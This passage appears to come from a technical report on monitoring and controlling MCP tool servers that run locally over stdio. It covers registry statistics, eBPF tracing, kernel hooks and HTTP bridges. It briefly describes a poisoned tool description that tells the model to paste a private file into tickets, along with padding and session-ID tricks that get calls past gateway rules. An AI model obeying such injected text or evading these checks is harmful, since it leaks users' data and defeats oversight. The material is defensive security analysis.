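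Network controls have even less access to tool descriptions. *MCPShield* (2026) notes that the server supplies both the description the client reads before a call and the text returned afterwards. Suppose an update to the issue server adds a sentence to the description of `create_issue`, telling the model to paste a private file into every ticket. The sentence goes from the server to the host over stdio, so a control on the server's outbound traffic can't remove it before the model reads it. An inspecting proxy might detect the file's contents in a later request to the tracker, but the address and the operation would both look normal. InfoQ's remedy is for the gateway to store a hash of each server's tool descriptions and hold back any update that substantively changes them. The gateway can do this only if it receives the `tools/list` response.

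## How many tool servers run locally over stdio?

A company that governs only network traffic needs to know how many of its tool servers use stdio. Public data show what developers offer, but not what a particular company uses. In August 2026, between 31% and 49% of the servers in MCP's official registry could run over stdio. The range is wide because the available counts distinguish local servers from remote ones more clearly than stdio from HTTP.

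### Two counts of the official registry

The official registry is a public catalogue of MCP servers. A developer's entry can list packages, which a host downloads and runs on the user's machine, or web addresses where the server is already running, or both. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted every server in the registry on 14 July and again on 22 August 2026. Afsar's program read the whole list and recorded what each developer had declared about the server, but didn't run any of the servers for these counts.

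| How the developer offers the server | 14 July 2026 | 22 August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only as a local package | 8,340 (50.4%) | 10,530 (43.6%) | 2,190 |
| Only as a remote service | 7,057 (42.6%) | 12,004 (49.7%) | 4,947 |
| Both | 852 (5.1%) | 1,224 (5.1%) | 372 |
| Neither declared | 299 (1.8%) | 377 (1.6%) | 78 |
| Total | 16,548 | 24,135 | 7,587 |

Remote-only servers grew by 70% in these 39 days and overtook package-only servers, which grew by 26%. Local servers lost share, but their number rose by more than 2,000, and new remote servers don't remove the local ones already on employees' laptops.

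Afsar doesn't claim a trend, because two snapshots can show only a difference. That caution seems right, since the registry gained about 195 servers a day, and a few companies publishing large batches of remote servers could therefore have produced much of the change.

### Does a local package always use stdio?

Each package in a registry entry declares its own transport, and some local packages use HTTP. A sample entry in Anthropic's registry documentation declares stdio for a package from npm, the public registry that `npx` downloads from. An example from Stacklok, a company that makes software for running MCP servers, is a server that looks up known software vulnerabilities. It comes as a container image and declares Streamable HTTP at a loopback address, `http://localhost:8080`.

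Afsar gives an exact count for one group of stdio servers, the npm packages that declare stdio. Their number grew from 5,804 to 7,414 between the two counts, while their share of the registry fell from 35.1% to 30.7%. This is a minimum for the total number of stdio servers because it excludes those published as Python packages or container images. The maximum is the number of servers with a local package, including those that also have a remote version. That number grew from 9,192 to 11,754, while their share fell from 55.5% to 48.7%.

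The maximum is probably the more useful figure for a company with a network gateway, because calls to a loopback address also bypass the gateway. The 1,224 servers that come in both forms are harder to classify. Anthropic explains that an entry can offer both so that the host can choose between them. Two employees could therefore use the same server, one through the gateway and the other over stdio.

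All of these figures rely on developers describing their servers correctly. The registry checks that a publisher owns the npm package it lists, but Afsar had to trust the transport that each publisher declared. Mastouri and colleagues had better evidence because they examined the servers' source code, but we can infer little from their much smaller set of servers about the thousands that developers have published since July 2025.

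### What did the 2025 study of clients find?

In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a program called MCPCrawler to collect listings from six MCP marketplaces. They discarded 8,890 of 16,950 server listings, mostly placeholders, inactive copies of other projects and projects without working code. That left 8,060 servers, along with 341 clients.

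The first version of their study, from September 2025, reported that 38.1% of clients used stdio and 56.9% used SSE, the older HTTP transport that Streamable HTTP replaced. But *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) says the study found that stdio was dominant.

The later summary follows the November 2025 revision, in which Guo and colleagues rewrote their analysis of transports. They reported that 339 of the 341 clients supported stdio, while only 95 supported Streamable HTTP. The introduction still gives the old percentages, which contradict these counts.

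The two sets of figures seem to have been counted differently. The old ones add up to about 100%, which suggests that each client was listed under a single transport. The new ones include every transport a client supports, and many clients support more than one. A client that supports both stdio and SSE may have been counted only under SSE in the first version. The revised figures are better to cite because it's clear what they measure.

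These figures describe what clients could do, and the study has no equivalent figures for the 8,060 servers. In August 2025, nearly every client could have started Ana's files server, but only 28% could have used Streamable HTTP, the current HTTP transport. A company that wanted to move all its tool calls to Streamable HTTP would have had trouble finding compatible clients. Client developers have had more than a year since then to add support.

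### What do package downloads measure?

Download counts come closer to showing what people use. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers on GitHub and the MCP marketplace Smithery. Stein also obtained monthly downloads for 3,854 of these servers from npm and PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

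Stein used a language model to sort the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. The files server's `read_file` would be a perception tool, and the issue server's `create_issue` would be an action tool. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mainly because developers installed more servers that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

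Developers normally get local stdio servers from npm and PyPI, so the shift towards tools that change things happened among the servers whose calls a network gateway is least likely to receive.

The 65% is a weak measure of what agents do, though. A download records an installation, but Stein counts it as one use of every tool on the server. If Ana installs the files server only to read documents, `write_file` and `read_file` are each counted as used once. A server with 40 tools also adds ten times as much to the total per download as a server with four.

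Download counts don't equal the number of installations, because an automated system that sets up a new virtual machine for every job may download the same server each time, while a laptop with a cached copy may download nothing. The counts also leave out remote servers and downloads from companies' private copies of the public registries. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The counts are good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that can change things, but they don't show that 65% of tool calls change anything.

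### Why do internet scans miss stdio servers?

Unlike registries and download counts, an internet scan can find running servers, but only those with a network address.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, gathered possible server addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, code-hosting sites, package registries and internet-wide scanners. A program then sent each address an MCP `initialize` request over HTTP. It confirmed a server if the response included a protocol version and a list of capabilities. (A repeat of the study would need another test for servers that support only the July 2026 version of MCP, which has no such request.)

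The npm search could easily find the package for the files server. Padilla's program would then send the request to the homepage and source code addresses listed in the npm record. Neither address is an MCP server, so the program would drop the package from its results, even if the files server were running on thousands of laptops. Padilla excludes stdio servers from the study for this reason, and the search by Zhou and colleagues has the same limit.

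Padilla confirmed 640 servers in four scans during July 2026. Of the 464 that responded in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers who put servers online only briefly, though slow servers would also have counted as missing. The scans didn't confirm servers that required a login before responding to the first request, so they undercount remote servers too, especially the better-protected ones.

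Padilla cites a larger estimate, from the internet-scanning company Censys, of more than 21,000 public MCP addresses in May 2026. Comparing this with the registry's 10,530 package-only servers doesn't show that two-thirds of MCP servers are remote, because each address is a running service, while a package is a program that any number of people can run. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that developers generally intend MCP servers to run locally or inside a trusted network, where Censys' scans can't reach them.

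### Listed, installed and called

The available figures describe servers at three different stages. A server is listed when a developer publishes it, installed when someone adds it to a host's configuration, and called when an agent's model picks one of its tools. Many listed servers are never installed.

Afsar tested this with 400 stdio servers chosen at random from the 7,258 active ones on npm. A program started each server once, without any credentials, and tried to connect to it.

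- 195 servers (48.8%) connected successfully.
- 150 (37.5%) failed to start or complete the connection.
- 53 (13.3%) needed credentials, as the issue server does.
- 2 (0.5%) were no longer available to download.

The program didn't retry, so some of the failures may have been temporary. Even so, more than a third of the listings were useless to someone who followed the entry. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 well-known servers picked by hand, 16 of them (66.7%) connected. A study that starts from popular servers will therefore overestimate the share of all servers that connect.

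The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. MCP lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but 58.8% of these tools had neither mark. A company that wanted stricter rules for action tools would have to classify most of the 2,766 tools itself.

Counts of source-code projects vary even more with the method. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found 148,919 projects on GitHub that matched MCP-related search terms. They narrowed these to 33,319, mostly by requiring at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes to the code). Requiring all three would have left only 3,703. These projects include clients and other software as well as servers, and the study doesn't sort them by transport.

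An organisation needs to know how many tool calls on its own machines never reach its gateway. Suppose Ana's host runs the files server and the issue server over stdio, and reaches the wiki server through the gateway. In one day, her assistant makes 40 calls to the files server, 5 to the issue server and 15 to the wiki server. Two of her three servers use stdio, but they receive 45 of the 60 calls, or 75%. If she stopped using the files server but left it installed, the stdio share would fall to 5 of 20 calls, or 25%.

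No public source gives the number of tool servers that run locally over stdio, because a stdio call leaves no record outside the laptop that identifies it as a stdio call. Servers that a company's own developers wrote may not appear in any public catalogue.

A company can start by counting the servers installed on its machines, since they are easier to count than calls. It needs that list anyway for complete mediation, because an unused files server can still read `budget.txt` if a model calls it.

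## What on the machine can observe stdio messages?

A company that wants to observe a call to Ana's files server has to do so on her laptop. The host sends the call, so the host's developers can log it or hold it for approval. Endpoint security software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of attack, records which programs start. The kernel carries every message from the client to the server, and on Linux an administrator can read them in transit.

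### What does the host record?

Every stdio call from Ana's assistant starts in the host, so a control in the right part of the host's code can catch all of them. The host also has the conversation that led to each call, which a gateway usually lacks. But each host's developers decide which controls to build into it.

Majeed and colleagues measured how much those decisions vary across 1,723 open-source hosts. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, dropped very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, and used a language model to identify the hosts. They read 50 hosts by hand to define their categories, then had a second model classify the rest from the most relevant source files. When they checked 30 hosts, 96.5% of the model's labels were right.

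| Control | Hosts that have it | Effect on a call to the files server |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 90.8% | The host may record the call, but can't stop it this way |
| Switching servers or tools on and off | 77.2% | The host refuses the call if the user has switched off the server or tool |
| Approval | 37.2% | The host holds the call until the user allows or denies it |

The 90.8% logging figure includes every host that logged any part of its MCP activity, so a host that recorded only the connection to the files server, and none of the calls, would count.

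40.0% of hosts had logging and on/off switches but no approval, the most common combination. Another 20.0% had neither switches nor approval, so the model could call any tool on any configured server.

The same server entry can therefore lead to different results on one laptop, depending on the host. NextChat logs a tool call and immediately sends it to the server. ChatMCP shows a dialog and writes nothing to the server until the user agrees. 5ire lets the user allow a tool once, always or never. If Ana picks "always" for `read_file`, 5ire won't ask her again, whichever file the model tries to read.

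These percentages come from source code, so they don't show which settings people use. The sample excludes Claude Desktop and other closed-source products, and it counts every host equally, regardless of how many users it has. About a fifth of the sample were tools for building or testing AI and MCP systems, whose developers may have had less reason to add an approval step.

Hosts also differ in where they keep the information a company would want to collect. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of hosts store their server entries in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common name, `mcp.json`. Some hosts use a database instead. An inventory program therefore has to know where each host stores its entries.

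Logs also vary between agents. *Commanding attention*, a blog post by Griggs for the security company Red Canary, shows that the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI keep their history files in different places and formats. The sample entries contain the user's prompts but not the tool calls that followed. They would show that Ana asked about her budget, but not which file the assistant opened.

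### What do process records show?

Endpoint security software can record the launch of a stdio server without any help from the host. In the format of Griggs' records, with most fields left out, the launch of Ana's files server would look like this:

```json
{
  "event_type_cd": "process_start",
  "user_name": "ana",
  "parent_process_name": "Claude",
  "process_command_line": "npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /Users/ana/Documents"
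}
```

The record identifies the user, the host that started the server, the package and the folder that Ana gave the server access to, which is enough for an inventory. It doesn't show which tools the model called, because the host starts the server once and then sends every call through the same stream. In Griggs' test, the server started about two seconds after Claude Code did. The record can be identical whether the model makes 40 calls in a day or none.

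The effects of a tool call sometimes leave records. Griggs wrote a stdio server with a single tool that created a file, then had Claude Code use it. The security software recorded the new file, the process that created it, and a chain of parent processes leading back to Claude Code, but not the tool's name. Griggs could infer the tool because the server had only one. If a server had several tools that write files, an investigator would have to guess which one was called.

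When Griggs moved the tool to a remote server and used HTTP, all that remained to observe on the laptop was one outbound connection from Claude Code. Process records therefore reveal more about the stdio servers that a gateway misses than about the remote servers it can govern.

To find the relevant records, Nebulock, a security company, suggests looking for AI applications that start `npx`, `node` or similar programs with `@modelcontextprotocol/`, `mcp-server-` or `mcp-remote` in the command line. This search would find Ana's files server but not her issue server, whose package is called `example-issue-server`. Listing every program that a host starts would catch the issue server too, but if the host is a coding agent, the list would also include many harmless programs. Alerts can also miss a server because, as Stacklok's *Shadow MCP* points out, companies have usually approved the host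 already, and security software often extends that trust to the programs the host starts.

Process records can also expose secrets. Nebulock warns that developers often put tokens in the command line of `mcp-remote`, a program that connects a host to a remote server. The security software then copies the token into its logs, where anyone with access to them can read it. Griggs' records would not include the issue server's token, because it is in an environment variable and those records contain no environment variables.

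### How does kernel tracing reconstruct a call?

An administrator can see the call itself by tracing the stream inside the kernel. Linux supports this through eBPF, which lets a privileged user load a small program into a running kernel and attach it to an event, such as the opening of a file. Before the program runs, a verifier in the kernel checks that it will finish and won't crash the system. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, the verifier checks only whether a program is safe to run, not what it is for.

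Alex Ilgayev's *MCPSpy* (2025) is an open-source tool that uses eBPF to record MCP messages. If Ana had a Linux laptop, it would capture her call roughly as follows:

1. The client writes the line of JSON, and the kernel handles the write with a function called `vfs_write`.
2. As that function finishes, MCPSpy's eBPF program checks whether the data looks like JSON. If so, it copies the data into a buffer, with the ID and name of the process that wrote it.
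3. The files server reads the line through a matching function, `vfs_read`, and the eBPF program makes a second copy.
4. An ordinary program outside the kernel collects both copies, checks that they are valid JSON-RPC and combines them into one record. The process that wrote the line is the sender, and the one that read it is the receiver.

For the last step, MCPSpy stores a hash of each written message and looks for a read that matches, as Linux Code Review Hub's *Non‑Intrusive MCP Observability with eBPF* explains. The record for Ana's call would contain:

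```json
{
  "transport_type": "stdio",
  "stdio_transport": {
    "from_pid": 4101, "from_comm": "host-app",
    "to_pid": 4127, "to_comm": "node"
  },
  "type": "request",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": {"path": "/home/ana/Documents/budget.txt"}
  }
}
```

This is everything the process record lacked, and neither the host nor the server had to cooperate. MCPSpy also records the response, so the company's log would contain the line about Ana's rent. A company that traces a files server is in effect copying the documents its employees' assistants read.

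MCPSpy has substantial documented limits. It works only on Linux and needs root privileges, so it couldn't run on Ana's Mac. It also ignores any message over 16 KB. A request to read a file is far shorter than that, but the response may be longer. A `write_file` call carries the whole new text in its arguments, so the log could miss the calls that change the most. According to Ilgayev's later documentation, MCPSpy also can't reassemble a message that a program reads or writes in several pieces.

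MCPSpy may also miss stdio messages when the host is built on Node.js, because such hosts probably use socket pairs. Programs can send data through a socket with functions that bypass `vfs_write`, and the documentation discusses stdio only in terms of pipes. A company should test MCPSpy with the hosts it uses before relying on the log.

Ilgayev describes the effect on performance as minimal but gives no measurements. Results from similar tools give a rough estimate. *AgentSight*, which also uses eBPF, slowed three Claude Code tasks by an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe*, which also tracks how an agent's actions spread through files and processes, slowed tasks by 4.5% to 8.0% in its tests. Each test had only a few runs, and one configuration was slightly faster than no tracing, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

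Tracing a message doesn't show what the server did next. The kernel can record each file a server opens and each connection it makes, but it labels these events with a process ID, not with the `id` of the tool call. In a 2026 conference talk, *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, Anand proposed that the server store the current request's ID where eBPF programs can read it. Any process the server starts would then inherit the request ID. This would work for servers a company writes itself, but a package from a public registry won't store the ID. One request ID per process also can't separate two calls that the same process handles at once. For a stdio server that handles one call at a time, the times of the request and response may be enough to link the call to its effects.

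### Why is observing a call not enough to refuse it?

MCPSpy's eBPF program runs as the kernel's read or write function finishes, so by the time it has copied a complete request on the server's side, the server has the request too. An alert might reach an administrator within a second, but the server would already have opened `budget.txt`.

The Linux kernel can refuse some operations through security hooks, which are functions it calls before it opens a file, makes a connection or starts a program. *LSM BPF Programs* (2020), part of the kernel documentation, explains that privileged users can attach eBPF programs to these hooks, and that a program can block an operation by returning an error. The server then receives the error instead of the file or connection.

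Such a block also applies if the files server starts another program to open a forbidden file, provided the rule includes child processes. A check on tool calls would miss that access, since the second program receives no MCP message.

The hooks described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Development* take operating-system objects as arguments, though, such as a path, an open file or a socket. None takes the name of a tool. One hook controls the creation of socket pairs, but denying that would stop a Node.js host from starting the server.

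| Rule a company might want | Can a kernel hook enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The files server may not open Ana's SSH keys | Yes, by path |
| The files server may read her documents but not change them | Yes, because a program states whether it wants to read or write when it opens a file |
| The files server may not use the network | Yes |
| The issue server may contact only the tracker | Yes, by IP address, if the address is stable and no other service shares it |
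| The issue server may create tickets but not delete projects | No, since both requests go to the same address, often over the same connection |
| A person must approve every new ticket | No |

The rules marked "yes" have to apply to the particular process that the host started. Both of Ana's servers run as `node`, so a rule based on the program's name would treat them alike and would also affect every other JavaScript program on the machine.

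*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this to a web browser. The operating system can control which folders the browser writes to, but only the browser can control which cookies it sends to a website. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, recommends using kernel controls as a backstop for fixed prohibitions and having another component evaluate actions such as sending an email.

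*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files that 64 software projects provide for coding agents. About 45% concerned events that the kernel can check, such as running a command or opening a file. Another 38% required inspecting a file's contents, and 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or style. These are developers' working rules, so the proportions may differ for a company's security policy.

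When a hook blocks access to a file, the server typically receives only an error saying that the operation wasn't permitted. The error doesn't show whether the model broke a rule or the file has the wrong permissions, so the model may keep trying. Zheng and colleagues' own system, ActPlane, returns a reason with the refusal, such as an instruction to run the tests before committing code. With this feedback and rules that track sequences of events, ActPlane resolved at least twice as many policy violations as the alternatives they tested, and slowed agents' work by 1.9%.

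A checkpoint can refuse `delete_project` and allow `create_issue` only if it reads the message before the server does. A host with an approval step can do this, but only for its own calls. The endpoint security company CrowdStrike collects the inputs and outputs of stdio tools through a proxy that the host starts in place of the server.

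## How does a bridge turn a stdio server into one a gateway can govern?

A bridge accepts tool calls over HTTP and passes them to a stdio server as lines of text. Each call is an HTTP request before it reaches the server, so a gateway can read the call and refuse it. This works well for the issue server, which can contact the tracker from almost any machine, but less well for the files server, which has to run where Ana's files are.

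Some gateways include a bridge and start the stdio server themselves. Others forward the calls they allow to a separate bridge program.

### How does one call cross the bridge?

Suppose Ana's company runs the issue server on one of its own machines, behind a gateway with a built-in bridge. Ana's server entry no longer needs a command or a token:

```json
"issues": {
  "url": "https://gateway.example.com/issues/mcp"
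}
```

When her assistant opens a ticket, the bridge does the following:

1. It accepts an HTTP POST from Ana's client, with the `tools/call` message in the body.
2. It checks Ana's login and the company's rules. If a rule forbids the call, the bridge returns a refusal and writes nothing to the server.
3. It finds a running issue server process for the call, or starts one.
4. It replaces the request's `id` with a number that no other pending request to that process has, and records the original `id` and the HTTP connection.
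5. It writes the message to the process's standard input as one line.
6. It reads lines from standard output until it finds the response with the new number.
7. It puts back the original `id`, sends the response over the recorded connection and deletes the record.

The check comes before the write, so a refused call never reaches the server. In step 2, the bridge also has to confirm that the HTTP headers match the body, because the stdio server never receives the headers.

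An HTTP body can spread its JSON over several lines, but a stdio message can't contain a line break, so the bridge has to put the message on one line before sending it. It must also finish writing one message before it starts the next, or two calls that arrive together could end up mixed in one line. *mermaid-cli 0.7.1*, a program that starts stdio servers, prevents this with a lock on standard input. It also keeps a table of pending requests, so it can send a second request before it receives a response to the first.

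### What happens when two clients send the same id?

Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben share one issue server process. Ana asks for ticket 17 and Ben for ticket 52, and both of their clients use `id` 1 (the `_meta` field is left out here):

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"get_issue","arguments":{"number":17}}}
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"get_issue","arguments":{"number":52}}}
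```

| Event | Bridge that keeps the original ids | Bridge that renumbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request arrives | Writes `id` 1 and records that 1 belongs to Ana | Writes `id` 501 and records that 501 is Ana's 1 |
| Ben's request arrives | Writes `id` 1 and overwrites Ana's record with Ben's | Writes `id` 502 and records that 502 is Ben's 1 |
| The server returns ticket 17 | Sends Ana's ticket to Ben and deletes the record | Sends it to Ana as `id` 1 |
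| The server returns ticket 52 | Finds no record and discards the ticket, so Ana's client waits until it times out | Sends it to Ben as `id` 1 |

Ben's client has no reason to reject ticket 17, because the response has the `id` it was waiting for. The gateway's log could also mislead an investigator, because it would show that Ben asked for ticket 52 but not that he received ticket 17, which he may not have had permission to read.

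MCP's official TypeScript library had this flaw until February 2026. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) explains that the library's HTTP component kept a table like the one above. If a developer reused one instance of the component for several clients, a second request with the same `id` replaced the first one's entry. Such clashes were likely because the library's clients number their requests from 0. Version 1.26.0 stops with an error when a developer reuses the component this way.

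A bridge can also keep clients apart by giving each one its own server process. *mcp-stdio*, an open-source bridge, does this for every session, so a response can't cross from one client to another. A bridge that assigns one process per user must still renumber requests, because Ana may have two hosts open, and both of their clients may number their requests from 0.

### What else does the bridge have to translate?

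To get progress updates on a slow call, a client adds a progress token to its request, and the server's updates carry that token instead of the request's `id`. Model Context Protocol requires each token to be unique among active requests, but Ana's client can't check which tokens Ben's client is using, so the bridge has to renumber the tokens as well. It also has to send its HTTP response as an event stream, which can deliver updates before the final result. A bridge that returns only a single JSON object has to discard the updates.

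When Ana's client cancels a call by closing its HTTP stream, the bridge has to write the cancellation message that stdio requires, with the number it gave her request:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"notifications/cancelled","params":{"requestId":501,"reason":"Client closed the stream"}}
```

Cancelling a request doesn't undo work the server has already done. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets a server ignore the cancellation message if it has already finished or can't stop. The bridge should discard any response that still arrives and shouldn't reuse the number 501 for another request in the meantime.

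The bridge cannot distinguish a lost network connection from a deliberate cancellation. Suppose Ana's Wi-Fi drops just after the issue server creates her ticket. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removed the option to resume a broken stream, so her client must resend the request under a new `id`, and the tracker may end up with two tickets. When *mcp-stdio* relays calls to a remote server, it avoids this by automatically retrying only requests that are safe to repeat, such as `tools/list`. For `create_issue`, someone has to check whether the first attempt worked.

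Time limits can cause the same problem. By default, agentgateway, an open-source gateway that can start stdio servers, returns an HTTP error if a server doesn't respond within 10 seconds. If the tracker needs 15 seconds to produce a report, calls for that report fail until an administrator raises the limit. When the time runs out, the bridge should also send the cancellation message, or the server may keep working on a result that no client is waiting for.

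If the server crashes, the requests it was handling are lost. The bridge has to return an error for each one, because the HTTP connections are still open and the clients would otherwise keep waiting. GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification*, written for its own agent workflows, requires the gateway to return an error and try to restart the server. The Model Context Protocol allows the client to retry lost requests on the new process. A bridge should leave that decision to the client, because the server may have carried out a request, such as creating a ticket, before it crashed.

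A bridge also has to handle text that isn't an MCP message. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 833 reports of faults in MCP servers. In one, a server from CircleCI, a company that automates software testing, printed a command's output to standard output, which disrupted its messages. A bridge can log such a line and skip it. But if the stray text doesn't end with a line break, it joins the next message, and the bridge may have to discard both. If that message was a response, the request it answered eventually times out.

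The log text that the server writes to standard error has no equivalent in HTTP. The bridge should save this text for whoever runs the server. Even if nobody wants the text, the bridge has to keep reading the stream, because a full buffer would hold up the server's tool calls.

Very large messages may need special treatment. *mcp-stdio* rejects HTTP requests larger than 10 MiB by default. In GitHub's draft, the gateway saves any response over 512 KB to a file and returns the file's path. This works only if the agent can open that path, and the draft warns that agents can get stuck in a loop when they can't.

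### How does a bridge handle servers that expect a handshake?

Clients that use the July 2026 version don't send the `initialize` request that older servers expect, so the bridge has to find out which kind of server it has started. It can send `server/discover`, and if it receives an unfamiliar error or no response, it can treat the server as older and send `initialize` itself.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, this test can shut down some older servers, including those built on MCP's official Rust library, because they exit if the first message they receive is anything other than `initialize`. The official TypeScript library therefore tests a second, temporary copy of the server. A bridge can do the same, or store the result of an earlier test to avoid the delay.

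Requests from the server to the client are harder to translate. An older server can pause in the middle of a call to send one, for example to ask the user a question. In the July 2026 version, the server instead returns a result that lists what it needs, and the client repeats the call with the answers. A bridge between the two versions would have to keep the original call open and match it to the repeated one. It would be simpler to tell the server during the handshake that the client can't answer questions, but tools that depend on the answers may then fail. *mcp-stdio* has a setting that removes such capabilities from a client's handshake. Its developers added the setting because the web version of Claude announced a capability it never used, so servers waited for answers that never came.

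If both the client and the server use the July 2026 version, the bridge has less to do. A restarted server can handle the next call without a new handshake. A company can also run several copies of the bridge without a shared session store, which remote servers used to need, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The bridge still has to renumber requests and translate cancellations.

Removing sessions also removes a source of access-control errors. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, set up agentgateway with one address that denied all tool calls and another that allowed them, then opened a session at the first and used its session ID at the second. The gateway applied the permissive rules but sent the call to the restricted server. Agentgateway 1.4.0 fixed this by checking which server each session belongs to. The gateway still needs this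 check for older clients, but the July 2026 version of MCP has no session ID to misuse.

Some gateways no longer support older clients. By November 2026, Microsoft's open-source gateway accepted only clients using the July 2026 version, according to Agent Security Index's *The best open-source MCP gateways in 2026* (2026). A company should check which versions its hosts support before picking a gateway.

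### Where does the server process run?

A gateway that starts a stdio server runs it on the gateway's own machine, and this determines which files and networks the server can access.

Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway for web APIs, was an early example. Its developers described a prototype called `mcp-bridge` in *Host MCP Servers via HTTP SSE with APISIX* and released it as a plugin in June 2025 (Deng, 2025, *Release Apache APISIX 3.13.0*). The gateway started the stdio server as a child process, queued calls to it and returned responses over SSE, MCP's older HTTP transport. Several worker processes on one gateway could share a session, but separate gateways couldn't.

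Apache APISIX's *mcp-bridge* now advises against using the plugin in new deployments and announces its removal. The page's sample configuration starts the files server with access to `/`, the top folder of the gateway's disk. Clients can then reach the gateway's files, which may include its configuration and keys, but not anything on Ana's laptop.

agentgateway also starts the server as its own child process, but anyone can install agentgateway on a laptop as well as on a company server. On Ana's laptop, the files server would still have access to her documents. agentgateway's *stdio Transport* lists the benefits over a direct stdio connection, including logins, permissions for each tool and the ability for several clients to share a server. It doesn't specify whether those clients share one process.

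TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, offers to run stdio servers for its customers. Its *What is Hosted Stdio-based MCP Server?* explains that an administrator can paste in a server entry in the format that code editors use. The gateway then runs the command in that entry, and clients connect to the gateway's address. TrueFoundry recommends this only for local development in code editors, so it may not suit a service that a whole department relies on.

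In all three products, the gateway's configuration contains a command to run, so anyone who can change it can run a program on the gateway's machine. A malicious package that would have compromised one laptop could now reach the credentials of everyone who uses the gateway. Administrators should specify an exact version of each package, as TrueFoundry advises, and limit who can add servers. GitHub's draft permits stdio servers only in containers.

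### What does a reverse bridge hide and reveal?

A reverse bridge is a stdio program that relays messages to a remote HTTP server. People use one when their host can start local servers but can't connect to remote ones, or can't handle a particular login. *mcp-stdio* works in this direction too. Ana could use it to reach the issue server through the gateway:

```json
"issues": {
  "command": "mcp-stdio",
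  "args": ["https://gateway.example.com/issues/mcp"],
  "env": {"MCP_BEARER_TOKEN": "secret-value"}
}
```

The host starts `mcp-stdio` and writes each call to its standard input. `mcp-stdio` sends the call to the gateway over HTTP, and the gateway's bridge writes it as a line to the issue server's standard input. Both the host and the issue server use only stdio, but every call passes through the gateway. The token in this entry gives access to the gateway, while the tracker's token stays on the company's machine.

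The entry looks like one for a local server, so an inventory that counts commands and addresses would misclassify it. To classify it correctly, the inventory has to identify the bridge program and read the address in its arguments. Process records usually include that address. The token should stay in `env`, as in the entry above, so that it doesn't end up in those records.

A reverse bridge is more visible on the network than an ordinary stdio server because its outbound requests are MCP messages, with the tool's name and arguments. A gateway that receives them can apply its usual rules. *mcp-stdio* also follows the `HTTPS_PROXY` setting, which matters if the address in the entry belongs to an outside server rather than the gateway.

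The host's and gateway's logs may differ slightly because *mcp-stdio* changes or drops some messages. If a remote server sends its list of tools in several pages, *mcp-stdio* merges them into one. It hides tools with invalid header settings and replaces empty arguments that some servers would reject. It can also drop a response that arrives after the user has cancelled the call.

A reverse bridge can't govern the files server by itself, because it only relays calls to a server that already accepts them over HTTP.

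### What changes when several people share a server?

Developers often write stdio servers for one user. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts agentgateway, points out that a stdio session lasts as long as the server process. A developer may therefore store information in the process and assume it belongs to one user.

Suppose the issue server has a `select_project` tool that remembers the user's choice. Ana selects the website project, and Ben then selects payroll. If they share a process, Ana's next ticket goes to payroll, even with correct renumbering. The server's developer can prevent this by making the project an argument of `create_issue`. A company that can't change the server can run a separate process for each user.

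Separate processes take up memory, and some may keep running after their users have left. *mcp-stdio* allows 100 sessions by default and refuses any more. It doesn't close idle sessions unless an administrator sets a time limit, so clients that disconnect without ending their sessions can use up the allowance. Clients that use the July 2026 version have no session ID, so a bridge needs something else, such as the user's login, to match them to processes.

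Credentials cause a similar problem. The issue server reads one tracker token when it starts. If everyone shares that process, the tracker records every ticket under the same account, and Ben can use any permission the token has. The gateway's log can show who made each call, but the tracker can't apply each person's permissions.

TrueFoundry lets an administrator put a placeholder in an environment variable, and the gateway replaces the placeholder with the caller's token. A process receives its environment when it starts, so users with different tokens need separate processes. *mcp-stdio* can instead put the user's name in the environment, for servers that support this, but the server would still need a way to get the user's tracker token.

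The bridge also gives the stdio server an HTTP address. Like any MCP server on HTTP, the bridge has to check the `Origin` header to keep out malicious web pages. Other programs can leave the header out, so the bridge also needs a login, which Model Context Protocol recommends. *mcp-stdio* accepts calls without a login unless the administrator sets one up, while GitHub's draft requires an API key in the gateway's configuration.

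Sample configurations can be too permissive. The one in agentgateway's stdio guide lets web pages from any site read the gateway's responses. This is convenient for testing, but an administrator should limit access to a short list of trusted sites before using the gateway with real data.

Even after these checks, a gateway may not read the whole call. Guan wrote a rule for agentgateway that blocked any request containing a certain phrase, then sent a request with long padding before the phrase. The gateway checked only the beginning of the request but forwarded all of it. A long `write_file` call could have evaded a rule the same way. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the whole body fails if the body is too long. But a failed "deny" rule still lets the request through, so administrators should write a rule that allows only requests it has fully checked.

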